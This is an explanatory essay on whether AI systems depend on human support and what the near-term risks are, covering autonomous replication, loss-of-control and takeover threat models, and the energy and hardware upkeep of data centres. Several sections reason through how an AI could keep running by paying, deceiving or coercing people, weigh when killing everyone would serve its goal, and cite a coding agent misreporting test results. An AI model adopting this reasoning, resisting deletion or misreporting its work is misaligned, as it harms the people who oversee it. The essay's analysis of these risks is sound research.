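# Can AI Act Without Human Support, and What Are Its Near-Term Risks?

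## The two claims and what "without human support" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, programming or planning. The public argument about its dangers is mostly about general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can each handle many kinds of task. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers, company heads and politicians have disagreed about whether such systems could escape human control or wipe out humanity. The disagreement was widely reported by the end of September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

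Many who reject that fear make two claims, often together. The dependence claim is that AI systems cannot take over unaided because they depend on people for electricity, chips, repairs and money. The information claim is that the realistic harms of the next few years are therefore misinformation, deception and a corrupted supply of information.

### Who makes the claims

In its strongest form, the dependence claim is that AI can't do anything without machines, and those machines depend on people to mine the metals, build the chip factories, keep the power stations going and pay the bills. People can stop doing any of that. On this view, a system clever enough to plan a takeover would also realize that getting rid of the people who maintain it would destroy it too. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article by four AI researchers including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, makes this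 argument. Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, holds a similar view. According to a summary from Georgia Tech, where he teaches, an AI system that got beyond human control would need robots to act for it, and a power source and infrastructure to maintain itself.

The claim is usually shorter in ordinary debate. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers on each side reason about AI risk, the optimists' version is that people can oversee AI systems, unplug them or shut them down. Security specialists tend to make a narrower claim. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, an AI officer at a consultancy, says the realistic near-term concern is criminals using AI to speed up familiar kinds of attack, rather than a top model roaming the internet.

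There is also a good case for the information claim. AI already produces plausible falsehoods easily and every day, so the harm doesn't depend on any new invention. Dishonest people use AI to fabricate things, and the systems also make errors in a confident tone. Both kinds of falsehood end up on the web, where people and AI systems look things up and repeat them, and each repetition makes the error look better supported. Legal60's *The AI Misinformation Avalanche* describes this loop and presents it as a threat overlooked amid fears of AI takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses several critics, including Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wants attention on known problems such as amplified misinformation. The American Spectator's *AI Will Not Destroy Humanity* makes both claims, that AI will not take over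 the world and that it will make the existing problem of misinformation worse.

### What a model is, and what keeps it running

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, for instance a question into an answer. Developers feed huge amounts of text or images into a large network of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units until the network's predictions improve, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, that the first stage of this training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

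A model's weights are the connection strengths produced by training. They are stored as a file of numbers, and whoever has the file can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run it, and the developer can never recall it.

The file does nothing by itself. To produce an answer, a computer has to load the weights into fast memory and pass the user's words through the whole network, which yields a small piece of text, often a single word or part of one. The computer adds that piece to the input and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Engineers call this process inference. It stops when the chips lose power, and it doesn't run between requests.

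For large models, the chips sit in data centres, which are big collections of networked, high-power computers that people use remotely. These centres need a lot of electricity and cooling.

Pulling the plug stops a single machine. It works less well against a model with copies in many places, because the model's file survives the power cut and another computer can load it. In a 2026 copying test, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, used a model whose weights file was about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science. That fits on a memory stick, but running the model takes a far more powerful machine than most people own.

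An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, gives the model the goal, carries out each action it outputs, reports the result and requests the next step. An agent that works for a week is running many thousands of short calculations in a row, with notes saved in files between them. Each calculation uses electricity and costs somebody money.

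### Four levels of doing without people

Human support means anything an AI system needs that people supply, including instructions, supervision, computing accounts, money, electricity, hardware, and repairs. A system can do without some of these but not others, and most confusion about "AI acting on its own" comes from not saying which. Four levels are enough to distinguish the cases.

| Level | What the AI system does without people | Everyday example | What people still supply |
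| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Finishes a task unaided | Asked to plan a week in Portugal, an agent compares flights, books the rooms and returns an itinerary | The goal, a check on the result, and everything the agent runs on |
| 2 | Runs for long periods unsupervised | An agent answers a shop's customer emails for a month, and the owner reads none of them | The original goal, the computing account and the money |
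| 3 | Finds its own computing power and copies itself | An agent earns money online, rents a server from a cloud company and starts a second copy there | The server, its electricity and its repairs, perhaps unknowingly |
| 4 | Maintains the power, chips and machines it runs on | A transformer at a power station fails, and robots under AI control build, deliver and fit a new one | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 differ in who corrects mistakes. On a short task, a person sees the result soon and can fix it. Over an unsupervised month, the agent has to catch its own mistakes, or they accumulate.

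At level 3, which researchers call autonomous replication, an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Copying the weights is relatively easy, but the copy also needs a machine with enough memory, software to run the model, and a way to keep using the machine, either by paying for it or by breaking in. Even then, the AI depends on people to maintain the hardware it runs on.

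Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls AI at level 4 self-sufficient, meaning that the systems and their machinery could keep multiplying if every human died. Cotra points out that this depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the models are. A model might be able to run a power station and still depend on people because nobody has installed the robots it would need.

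A system can reach the levels out of order. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, a program that locked victims' files and demanded payment, copied itself onto hundreds of thousands of computers by following a fixed script, so self-copying does not require general competence. Conversely, an agent could be excellent at day-long tasks and have no means of paying for a server. Evidence that a system has reached one level is therefore weak evidence that it has reached the next.

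Sceptics also use the same words to mean different levels. Mueller's point about robots and power sources concerns level 4. Watkins is talking about level 3 when doubting that a top model could copy itself at present, given the resources it needs. Michael Hiltzik's L.A. Times column, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), makes the broadest claim, that nothing AI does happens entirely on its own. Hiltzik's evidence is that engineers had switched off safeguards or left systems unattended. This concerns who set things in motion and leaves open what the systems needed afterwards, since a forest fire can keep burning without the camper who started it. All three could be right, and an unattended agent at level 2 could still do a good deal of damage.

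### Takeover, loss of control and false information

Takeover, a broader category than extinction, means AI systems gaining lasting power over humanity's decisions, whether or not anyone is killed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three extreme outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, with no real influence over humanity's future. Only the first would remove the people AI depends on. Cotra likewise thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while people still did key physical work for them.

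Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It may be local and fall far short of takeover. The AI need not resist, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively hand over control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes control that is extremely costly to regain from control that is impossible to regain. An AI's dependence on human support is a stronger argument against the impossible case than against the costly one. For example, a system with copies on thousands of rented servers would still need electricity that people supply, so in principle people could stop it. But doing so might mean switching off machines that hospitals and banks also need.

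Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) describes a con artist who posed as a San Francisco 49ers player and spread that claim across the internet. When victims checked with a search engine, its AI confirmed the claim. The con artist's posts were disinformation, but the AI's answer was only misinformation because the AI did not intend to deceive anyone. A group's coordinated campaign to shift opinion, often covert, is usually called an influence operation.

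Deception means causing false beliefs, either on purpose or through a trained tendency. With AI it has two senses, which call for different remedies. People may use AI to deceive, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice. The model itself may also mislead its user, as when a coding agent reports that its program passed tests it never ran. The model need not be conscious or malicious to do this, because training can reward answers that look successful, and a model can learn to produce them. If a chatbot gets a date wrong and nothing in its training pushed it towards that falsehood, the error is misinformation but not deception.

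The information ecosystem is the set of sources, platforms and habits through which a society learns what is true. It includes newspapers, search engines, encyclopaedias, social media, and the custom of checking one source against another. In the 49ers case, the victims did look the man up, but the fraud worked because this checking failed.

Near-term means from now to about 2029. This covers most of the period in the most serious warnings, such as Coxon's, and is soon enough for tests of current systems to be somewhat relevant. Harms that could only occur later may still be worse.

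### Why one claim does not follow from the other

The information claim follows from the dependence claim only with two further assumptions. The first is that a system that needs people cannot do catastrophic damage. The second is that false information ranks first among the remaining harms.

An army could put a crude AI system in charge of launching missiles. The system would depend on people at every level, and they would gladly support it because they wanted what it did. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy. Richards and colleagues, who make both claims, also accept this. They grant that AI could be involved in the deaths of millions, and think flawed, limited systems are the more likely cause.

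Dependence does not by definition rule out takeover either, since a system might pay, persuade or frighten people into keeping it running. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion piece that defends the dependence claim, names influence over people as the most likely way advanced AI could exert control. If that is right, the two claims are in tension, because AI's dependence on people offers less protection as AI gets better at deceiving them.

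The opposite combination is just as coherent. Suppose an agent reached level 3 tomorrow, rented its own server and paid for it by doing translation jobs. Something like a billion people would still ask chatbots questions that week, and the false answers would vastly outnumber any harms from the agent. How common a harm is depends on how many people use AI and for what. Whether it is also the most serious harm is a separate question, and people who call misinformation the "real" danger do not always say whether they mean the most common harm or the most serious one.

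Many writers hold one claim without the other. Hiltzik names job losses and environmental damage as the present harms. The Live Science piece puts cyber disruption and economic upheaval first, and says people were already very good at misinformation before AI. Random Lengths News considers unreliable answers the danger because it regards AI as unintelligent, and that worry would apply whether humans or machines maintained the power stations.

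The claims are also linked more loosely, through limited attention. Richards and colleagues argue that governments and researchers can only attend to so much, so making extinction a global priority takes effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. Because it concerns where effort should go, it could be sound even if AI needed no human support.

### What each kind of evidence can show

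Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven, with firm data on some harms and only modelling, laboratory studies and theory on others. Arguments show what follows if their assumptions hold. Engineering facts establish what AI systems need today, but give only hints about what robots might supply later. Controlled tests show what a model can do when researchers instruct it and give it the tools, not how often it would happen unprompted. A real incident proves that something can happen outside the laboratory, though companies often report these incidents themselves and nobody knows how many cases go unseen. Experiments on people can isolate the effect of an AI-written message on belief, usually among volunteers and over a short time. Records of actual campaigns show what people tried and how far it spread, but seldom whether it changed anyone's mind. Surveys measure what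 people believe, remember and fear.

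## The argument that AI needs us, and the replies

### The argument in steps

AI Impacts, a group that researches how advanced AI might affect the world, has published a careful version of the argument that AI needs people. It was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and who compared losing to a powerful AI to everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that both sides can lose a conflict, because if everyone dropped dead tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations and the AI would stop too.

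Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems run on machines that need electricity and repairs, and that wear out.
2. People do essential parts of this work, and AI systems can't yet do it for themselves.
3. So if everyone died, AI systems would eventually stop too.
4. An AI system that set out to take over would have long-term goals, which it couldn't pursue once it stopped.
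5. A system capable of taking over would understand all this.
6. So it wouldn't kill everyone until it could replace the people it needs.

Many sceptics add a seventh step that the AI Impacts post does not take. They argue that people can withhold whatever they supply, so an AI that needs them can't rule them either.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute today. The power grid has many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. AI Impacts estimates that the chips that run AI models last about five to seven years. New ones come from a global supply chain, one of the most complicated ever created, in which only a few companies can do each part of the work. Engineers pass on much of the skill through apprenticeship rather than in writing, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. Cotra, who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, agrees in Planned Obsolescence that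 AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would stop working too. The main disagreements are about how long step 2 will stay true and about steps 4 to 7.

### Ways round the problem

AI Impacts considers four objections to its own argument. One is that a sufficiently clever AI could work out the whole supply chain by itself. Perhaps it could, but it wouldn't know until it tried. An AI that killed everyone before testing its plan would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robot hands as good as human ones wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't make a chip without years of training.

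An obvious reply is that an AI could practise first. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, since it is much easier to spot an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than one lying about its goals. But the practice needn't be secret. If a chip company puts AI systems in charge of its factory because they are cheaper, the systems practise openly at the company's expense. AI Impacts recognises part of this problem when it mentions that people might ask an AI to prove it could rebuild itself, for example by designing self-copying spacecraft. It calls that an obviously dangerous request, but a contract to automate a power station looks like ordinary business.

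The AI could also enslave or persuade the experts until it has learned what they know. AI Impacts answers that this would be much harder than winning over a small group, because the AI would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries and have different loyalties. That is a fair point about chip-making, but chips last for years, so an AI that already had enough of them wouldn't need the chip-makers for some time. In the first weeks it would need electricity and repairs, which come from people much closer to each data centre.

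The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power or kill anyone. It admits that this doesn't cover every case, since some people commit murder-suicide.

Step 6 also assumes that the AI has something to lose. Suppose a system cares only about some distant goal. Let *p* be the chance that it could keep running after killing everyone, and *q* the chance that it would still be running, with the same goal, if it left people alone. Killing everyone serves its goal better only if *p* is larger than *q*. Today *p* is close to zero, which is why the dependence argument is strong. But *q* can be close to zero too. A system that expected its developers to delete it next month might put *q* at 1 in 1,000, and would then prefer a 1 in 100 chance of running without people.

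Such a system would have a third option, to take control and keep people working, with a chance of success *r*. While AI systems need people, *r* is probably larger than *p*, because the AI wouldn't have to replace anybody, although living people could fight back. Dependence therefore gives a calculating AI a reason to prefer ruling people to killing them, which is less comforting than sceptics usually make it sound.

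One commenter complained that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because its author hadn't imagined being the AI and trying to solve them. An AI could partly solve them by stockpiling spare chips or shutting down most of its copies to save power. Cotra mentions that AI systems could also compress themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. These measures would give the system more time, but it would still eventually need a new source of chips.

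### Can a machine want to take over?

Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, also think AI will never rule the world, but for a reason that would hold even if robots ran every power station. In *Why AI will never rule the world*, Dormehl (2022) interviewed them about their book. They argue that every AI system is a piece of mathematics and that nobody can write down the mathematics of the brain, so nobody can build consciousness, will or intelligence into a machine. Landgrebe says scientists have no full model of even the simplest bacterial cell, let alone of billions of connected neurons. A machine without a will can't have an evil will, so Smith concludes that people should fear machines only as they fear guns, because of who is using them.

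The comparison with guns is good and applies to most of the harm that people do with AI now. The argument before it rests on a weak assumption, that engineers must understand a thing before they can build it. Training already produces models with abilities that nobody could have written out as equations. In an interview published about two months before ChatGPT's release, Landgrebe told Dormehl that he had told customers who asked for chatbots that chatbots wouldn't work, because nobody could model such a system properly.

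Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines aren't conscious, it isn't clear that this matters for safety. Bengio and colleagues define dangerous capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about whether it has experiences. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was steering towards something its makers hadn't asked for, though nobody would say it had a will. If a far more capable system steered as reliably towards keeping its own computing account open, it would cause people the same trouble whether or not it wanted anything.

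This argument is also in tension with the dependence argument. According to step 4, a dangerous AI would have long-term goals and so would value its survival, whereas Landgrebe and Smith say it couldn't have goals of its own. A sceptic can still combine the two by arguing that the AI either has long-term goals and spares people in order to survive, or has none and so has no reason to attack.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a model might conclude it is inside a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players, or that training might produce something like a paranoid or violent personality. Such a system could act destructively and consistently without ever working out who would repair the power grid afterwards. Amodei presents these as possibilities, and rejects the view that theory alone shows AI will turn on people.

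### The villain who needs accomplices

Adam Elkus's sceptical case in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) starts from a scenario by the science writer Stuart Ritchie, in which a brilliant villain wants to rule the world but can't lift a finger without help. The villain persuades, bribes and blackmails a huge network of people, and enough of them comply to bring about a catastrophe. Elkus thinks this scenario leaves out how hard it is to get people to do what you want.

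The main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it in near secrecy, and needed to know who in Ukraine would resist and who would collaborate. Informants told spies what the spies wanted to hear, and the spies did the same for senior officials, so the information that reached Putin was badly wrong. Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the many things that get in the way of a plan, and Putin faced it even with a state and an army.

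People also cheat machines. Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the software that managed them into raising prices. Much of the data an AI would use to understand people is fake, because fraudsters make up clicks and users for money. Even with enormous resources, American health authorities couldn't get the whole public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. If an AI tried to run a conspiracy, some of the helpers it hired would take the money and do nothing, and others would do the job badly and say it was finished.

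Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the doom scenarios. Friction makes a long, delicate plan much less likely to work. If a plot needs 20 people in a row to do their part, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing it, the plot succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. Success is more likely if the AI can approach thousands of people and needs only a few to say yes, or if it can repeat a failed step. Putin's case is also less reassuring than Elkus intends. The invasion failed to achieve its aims but was still a disaster for a great many people. When the essay appeared in the summer of 2023, Putin was still ruling Russia, with the help of people who had misinformed him.

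### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader argument that doesn't depend on AI's need for electricity. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a powerful general technology, like electricity or the internet, which people can and should keep under control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power. A brilliant system that can only answer questions about lost parcels has less power than a crude one that can open the gates of a dam.

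In a later guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they don't expect AI to keep improving itself until nobody can stop it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power come from what people let it do, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI without first making it share human values, and that controlling it this way doesn't look especially hard. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In their view, few real tasks are like chess, where computing power alone gives a machine a decisive advantage.

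This argument is stronger than the plain dependence claim because it would still hold if robots could maintain a power station. A company could own such robots and still limit what they do.

One argument is that humans dominate other species through organised groups with technology, not individual cleverness, so a clever machine on its own shouldn't worry anyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts this explanation of human power, but argues that AI agents could also form groups, use technology and invent more of it. Amodei's scenario already involves such a group, with millions of copies working together.

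A more serious difficulty is that external limits on AI last only as long as people maintain them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the limits are, and should be, external, but they call their view a prescription as well as a prediction, so they aren't promising that people will maintain them. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies may cut back safeguards, such as limits on what a system can access, when competitors are moving fast and the safeguards cost money. If enough companies do that, AI systems gain power through the companies' choices, without having to seize it.

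### Ruling people without replacing them

Human rulers have depended on the people they ruled, which is evidence against step 7, the claim that an AI that needs people can't rule them. Kings needed farmers to feed their armies, and dictators need soldiers to drive their tanks. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines power as the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different goals, a definition that fits rulers and machines equally well. Money is one example, and a system without hands can hold and spend it.

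Rulers who depend on their subjects survive because the subjects find it hard to all stop obeying at the same time. If an AI system ran a country's payments and its owners could no longer correct it, the ten thousand engineers it depended on could stop it by walking out together. An engineer who walked out alone would lose a salary, and the system would keep running with the other 9,999.

An AI would be more exposed than a dictator in one way, because a large model needs a lot of chips in one place and cutting the power to a few buildings could stop many copies at once. It would be safer in another way, because most of the people who support it don't do so on purpose. An electrician who repairs a substation to keep the power on in homes and hospitals also restores it to a data centre on the same line, and nobody has to persuade the electrician to help the AI. The people who want to stop the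 system have to find each other, agree, and accept the losses.

That cost may grow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet be unable to do so in practice because it has no other way to do the work. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* compares this with the power grid, which people could shut down in principle but only at immense cost. To avoid this, Sienicki and Sienicki suggest independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the job, and regular practice at switching over.

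The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes loss of control in a way that fits this picture better than it fits the dependence argument. Its definition includes cases in which people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. Loss of control requires systems that have the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that allows it.

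They list seven relevant capabilities for an AI system: planning and acting independently, evading oversight, making or maintaining copies of itself, deceiving people, persuading them, inferring what they believe and want, and using information about itself and its situation, for example to tell when it is being tested. Running a power station and making chips aren't on the list, because an AI that can get people to do these things doesn't need to do them itself.

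The survey also reports why some experts find loss of control implausible. They argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Neither argument is that AI needs people. The survey, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but fell well short of the level required, partly because agents couldn't work alone for long enough. It added that the length of task agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months, so this part of the assessment will become outdated fastest.

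### Where the helpers would come from

Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the idea that it could take over the world. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps 50 million AI systems, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think many times faster than people. He replies briefly that such systems could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. They might not need a physical presence at all, since people already do plenty of things on behalf of others they have never met. In a footnote, he adds that AI systems could manipulate large numbers of people or pay them.

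Amodei's answer addresses the claim that a system without a body can't affect the physical world. It is weaker against the claim that the system needs people, because a self-driving car can't repair an electrical transformer, and paying or manipulating people only works while there are people. So his answer is good on whether AI could take control, but on human extinction it depends on the fleet of robots.

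Paying people is the simplest way for an AI to get human help. It could work even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will never become much good at persuading people to act against their own interests, because a wage makes the work serve their interests. A courier who collects a parcel for an online customer has no reason to ask whether the customer is a person. To pay people, an AI needs money and a way to hold it without having it frozen.

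An AI could also use deception to get people to do jobs they would refuse if they understood them. It could divide the work so that no single helper sees what it is for, as criminal groups do. But the more it hides from its helpers, the less they can warn it when something is going wrong, a problem Putin also had.

Threats can also be made without a physical presence. Elkus quotes a point Ritchie takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, that hackers and scammers already use extortion and blackmail, and steal huge amounts of money, entirely over the internet. But coercion works better for getting someone to do a single act than for getting years of skilled maintenance. A frightened engineer can go to the police or do the work badly, and bad work on a power grid or in a chip factory shows up quickly.

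Some people might help an AI without any inducement. Bengio and colleagues note that as people become emotionally attached to AI systems, some may try to remove the restrictions on them for ethical reasons. They cite an OpenAI report that found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Other figures in the survey imply that ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users, so this comes to roughly a million people. Being attached to a chatbot is very different from helping it escape, and nobody knows how many of these people would do so, but a conspiracy of this kind would need very few of them.

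### People may remove the dependence themselves

People may themselves remove AI's need for human support, for ordinary commercial reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a process that starts with AI systems writing emails and handling paperwork. Later they run projects, then departments, and eventually supply chains too large for anyone to follow. At each stage, companies that keep human managers are slower than those that don't, so replacing the managers looks unavoidable even though nobody set out to give up control.

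*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that if AI does most of the work, people will earn and spend a shrinking share of the money. AI-run businesses that use land, energy and raw materials more profitably can outbid people for them. Markets might then stop producing things that people need to live, because other customers pay better. The dependence argument doesn't rule this out, because step 6 is about what an AI would decide to do, and here no AI decides to harm anyone.

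The two camps differ most on how soon any of this could happen. Cotra expects AI companies and chip-makers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can do the work, because it would be faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits have to change as well as technology. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recalls the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, since AI would be better within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. Another example, from the newsletter's guide, is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

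Both sides could be right about different parts of the supply chain. A chip factory has far more freedom to replace its staff than hospitals and air traffic control, which answer to regulators and the public. But the AI industry also needs mines, transformer factories and power grids, which change slowly. A self-sufficient AI would need every part, so human support would remain necessary until the slowest part was automated. That favours Narayanan and Kapoor on when human support could become unnecessary.

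It doesn't help as much with control. Suppose automation cuts the number of people that AI can't do without from five million to five thousand. Step 6 would still hold, because AI would still depend on people. But five thousand people are much easier to pay, deceive or threaten than five million, though they would also find it easier to organise a strike if they realised that AI depended on them. Dependence may therefore lose much of its value as a safeguard against takeover well before it disappears.

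### Which outcomes dependence rules out

People argue most about extinction and lasting control by AI, but two smaller outcomes should be considered too. One is a temporary disaster, in which an AI system does severe damage before people stop it and recover. The other is persistence, in which an AI keeps running somewhere against its owner's wishes without gaining wider power. The verdicts below assume that AI systems can't yet maintain their own power supply and chips.

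| Outcome | What dependence does | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Rules it out for now as a sensible plan, and delays it after that | An AI that wants to survive would need to replace the workers first. An AI that miscalculated or didn't care could still try, and so could people using AI as a weapon |
| Lasting control | Leaves it open | An AI could keep the people it needs by paying, deceiving or threatening them, though they might stop it by acting together |
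| Temporary disaster | Leaves it open | The damage might take only hours or days, and the power stays on that long without anyone deciding to help |
| An AI that merely persists | Leaves it open | Others maintain the machines for their own reasons, and may not know what is running on them |

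## How many people it takes to keep AI running

The dependence argument holds only while AI systems can't maintain their own power supply and chips. How reassuring it is depends on what people do for these machines, how soon the machines would stop without that work, and how many people the work requires.

### Electricity and cooling

Without people, the electricity would fail first. In the Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, a power engineer who writes as Una estimated how long the lights would stay on in a zombie apocalypse. At most coal-fired stations, bulldozers push coal onto a conveyor that fills bunkers above the burners. Full bunkers hold enough for between 8 hours and a little over a day, and an alarm that needs a response goes off every one to three hours on average. Una expected many unstaffed coal stations to shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas-fired stations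 would run until the pipelines lost pressure, in one to three days. A nuclear station might last a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric dam days or weeks.

Most stations would never get that far, because the grid that connects them would fail first. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and when one station drops out, the others have to carry its load. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how the Texas grid nearly failed during a winter storm in February 2021. Generators couldn't meet demand, and the frequency of the current, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4 before operators could disconnect enough customers. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours, even though engineers were working hard to prevent it. Una guessed that a grid with no engineers would have scattered blackouts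 within four to six hours, and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) likewise estimates that fossil-fuel stations would run for 24 hours at most.

Una's estimates are informed guesses, made partly for fun. They also date from a time when coal supplied about half of American electricity, and it supplies far less now. Warning would make a big difference. If a skeleton staff had time to split the grid into separate islands, Una thought, coal stations could burn the 45 to 60 days of fuel they usually have on hand, and nuclear stations could run for perhaps a year or more.

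Most data centre operators have diesel generators to keep running for a while after the grid fails, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). The institute's reliability standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, the trade magazine Mission Critical reported. In *Refueling Diesel*, Kelly considers 48 hours of backup for a 500-megawatt site and argues that refilling the tanks during an outage would be nearly impossible. Kelly's employer sells a rival kind of backup power, but the arithmetic supports this claim. Running 500 megawatts for 48 hours takes 24 million kilowatt-hours. A diesel generator produces roughly 3.7 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the site would burn about 6.5 million litres, or more than 200 road tankers' worth. People also have to check the oil and fix generators that won't start, and according to National Geographic,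 most generators would last only a day or two unattended.

Cooling depends on the same electricity. Nearly all the power a chip uses becomes heat. If the pumps and fans stopped, a hall full of AI chips would overheat within minutes, and the servers would shut down automatically to avoid damage. If the power stayed on, the cooling would probably run for weeks or months before clogged filters, leaks and worn pumps became serious problems.

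### Repairs and replacement chips

Hardware in a big AI data centre often breaks. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports on a real training job that used about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. Hardware faults caused 78 per cent of them, and faulty memory was the most common. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure roughly every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

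Software already handles much of this by detecting the fault, moving the work to healthy machines and restarting the job. *SIGMA* (2025), on training with a new type of AI chip, reports that the average recovery time fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes within months. A person still has to repair the broken machine, though, and the repair time depended mostly on when outside technicians could come. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many repairs needing the vendor.

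Suppose no vendor ever came and those failures were permanent. At 2 per cent a month, half the machines would be gone after 34 months, and at 5 per cent, after 14. Training would suffer much sooner than ordinary use, because training a large model ties thousands of chips together and one failure can halt the whole job, while answering a question takes one server or a few. A shrinking data centre could keep running old models long after it had become useless for training new ones.

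The processors last longer than people often say. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the popular claim that they last "three years at most" to an anonymous Google engineer, quoted by an anonymous investor. In the best-cooled section of Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, over 95 per cent of the GPUs still worked after three years. After six years, the share ranged from over 60 to over 90 per cent, depending on how close they were to the cold air. Fortune (2025) mentions Google AI chips still in full use after eight years. Technicians maintained the equipment around Titan's chips, so its records don't show how long chips would last in an abandoned building. Owners often replace chips before they fail, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

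### Chip factories, mines and transport

Making a new chip involves far more people and places than running an old one. Globaia mapped the physical supply chain from raw materials to AI services and found 109 stages across 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Workers mine very pure quartz, refine it into silicon wafers, and use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto the wafers with light. In the personal blog post *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng puts the price of one advanced chip factory at $20 billion to $40 billion.

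If the supply of new chips stopped tomorrow, data centres would keep running on the chips they have and lose capacity as those failed. But every layer also depends on transport. Lorries and trains bring diesel and coal, so a transport strike could stop a data centre years before a lack of new chips did.

### A worked example

The table describes what would happen to a data centre with 48 hours of diesel if everyone in the world stopped work at midnight. It shows each layer separately, as if all the others still worked.

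| Layer | What people do | How long the machines could run without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid electricity | Feed in fuel, answer alarms, balance the network | About a day |
| Backup generators | Refill the tanks, check the oil | Up to two days after the grid fails |
| Cooling | Clean filters, mend pumps, treat water | Probably weeks to months |
| Repairs | Replace failed parts | 14 to 34 months until half the machines are gone |
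| Replacement chips | Order, deliver and install them | Roughly three to eight years |
| Chip factories and mines | Run and fix the equipment, dig the quartz | As long as the existing chips and spares last |
| Transport | Deliver fuel, parts and staff | Days for diesel, about two months for coal, years for chips |

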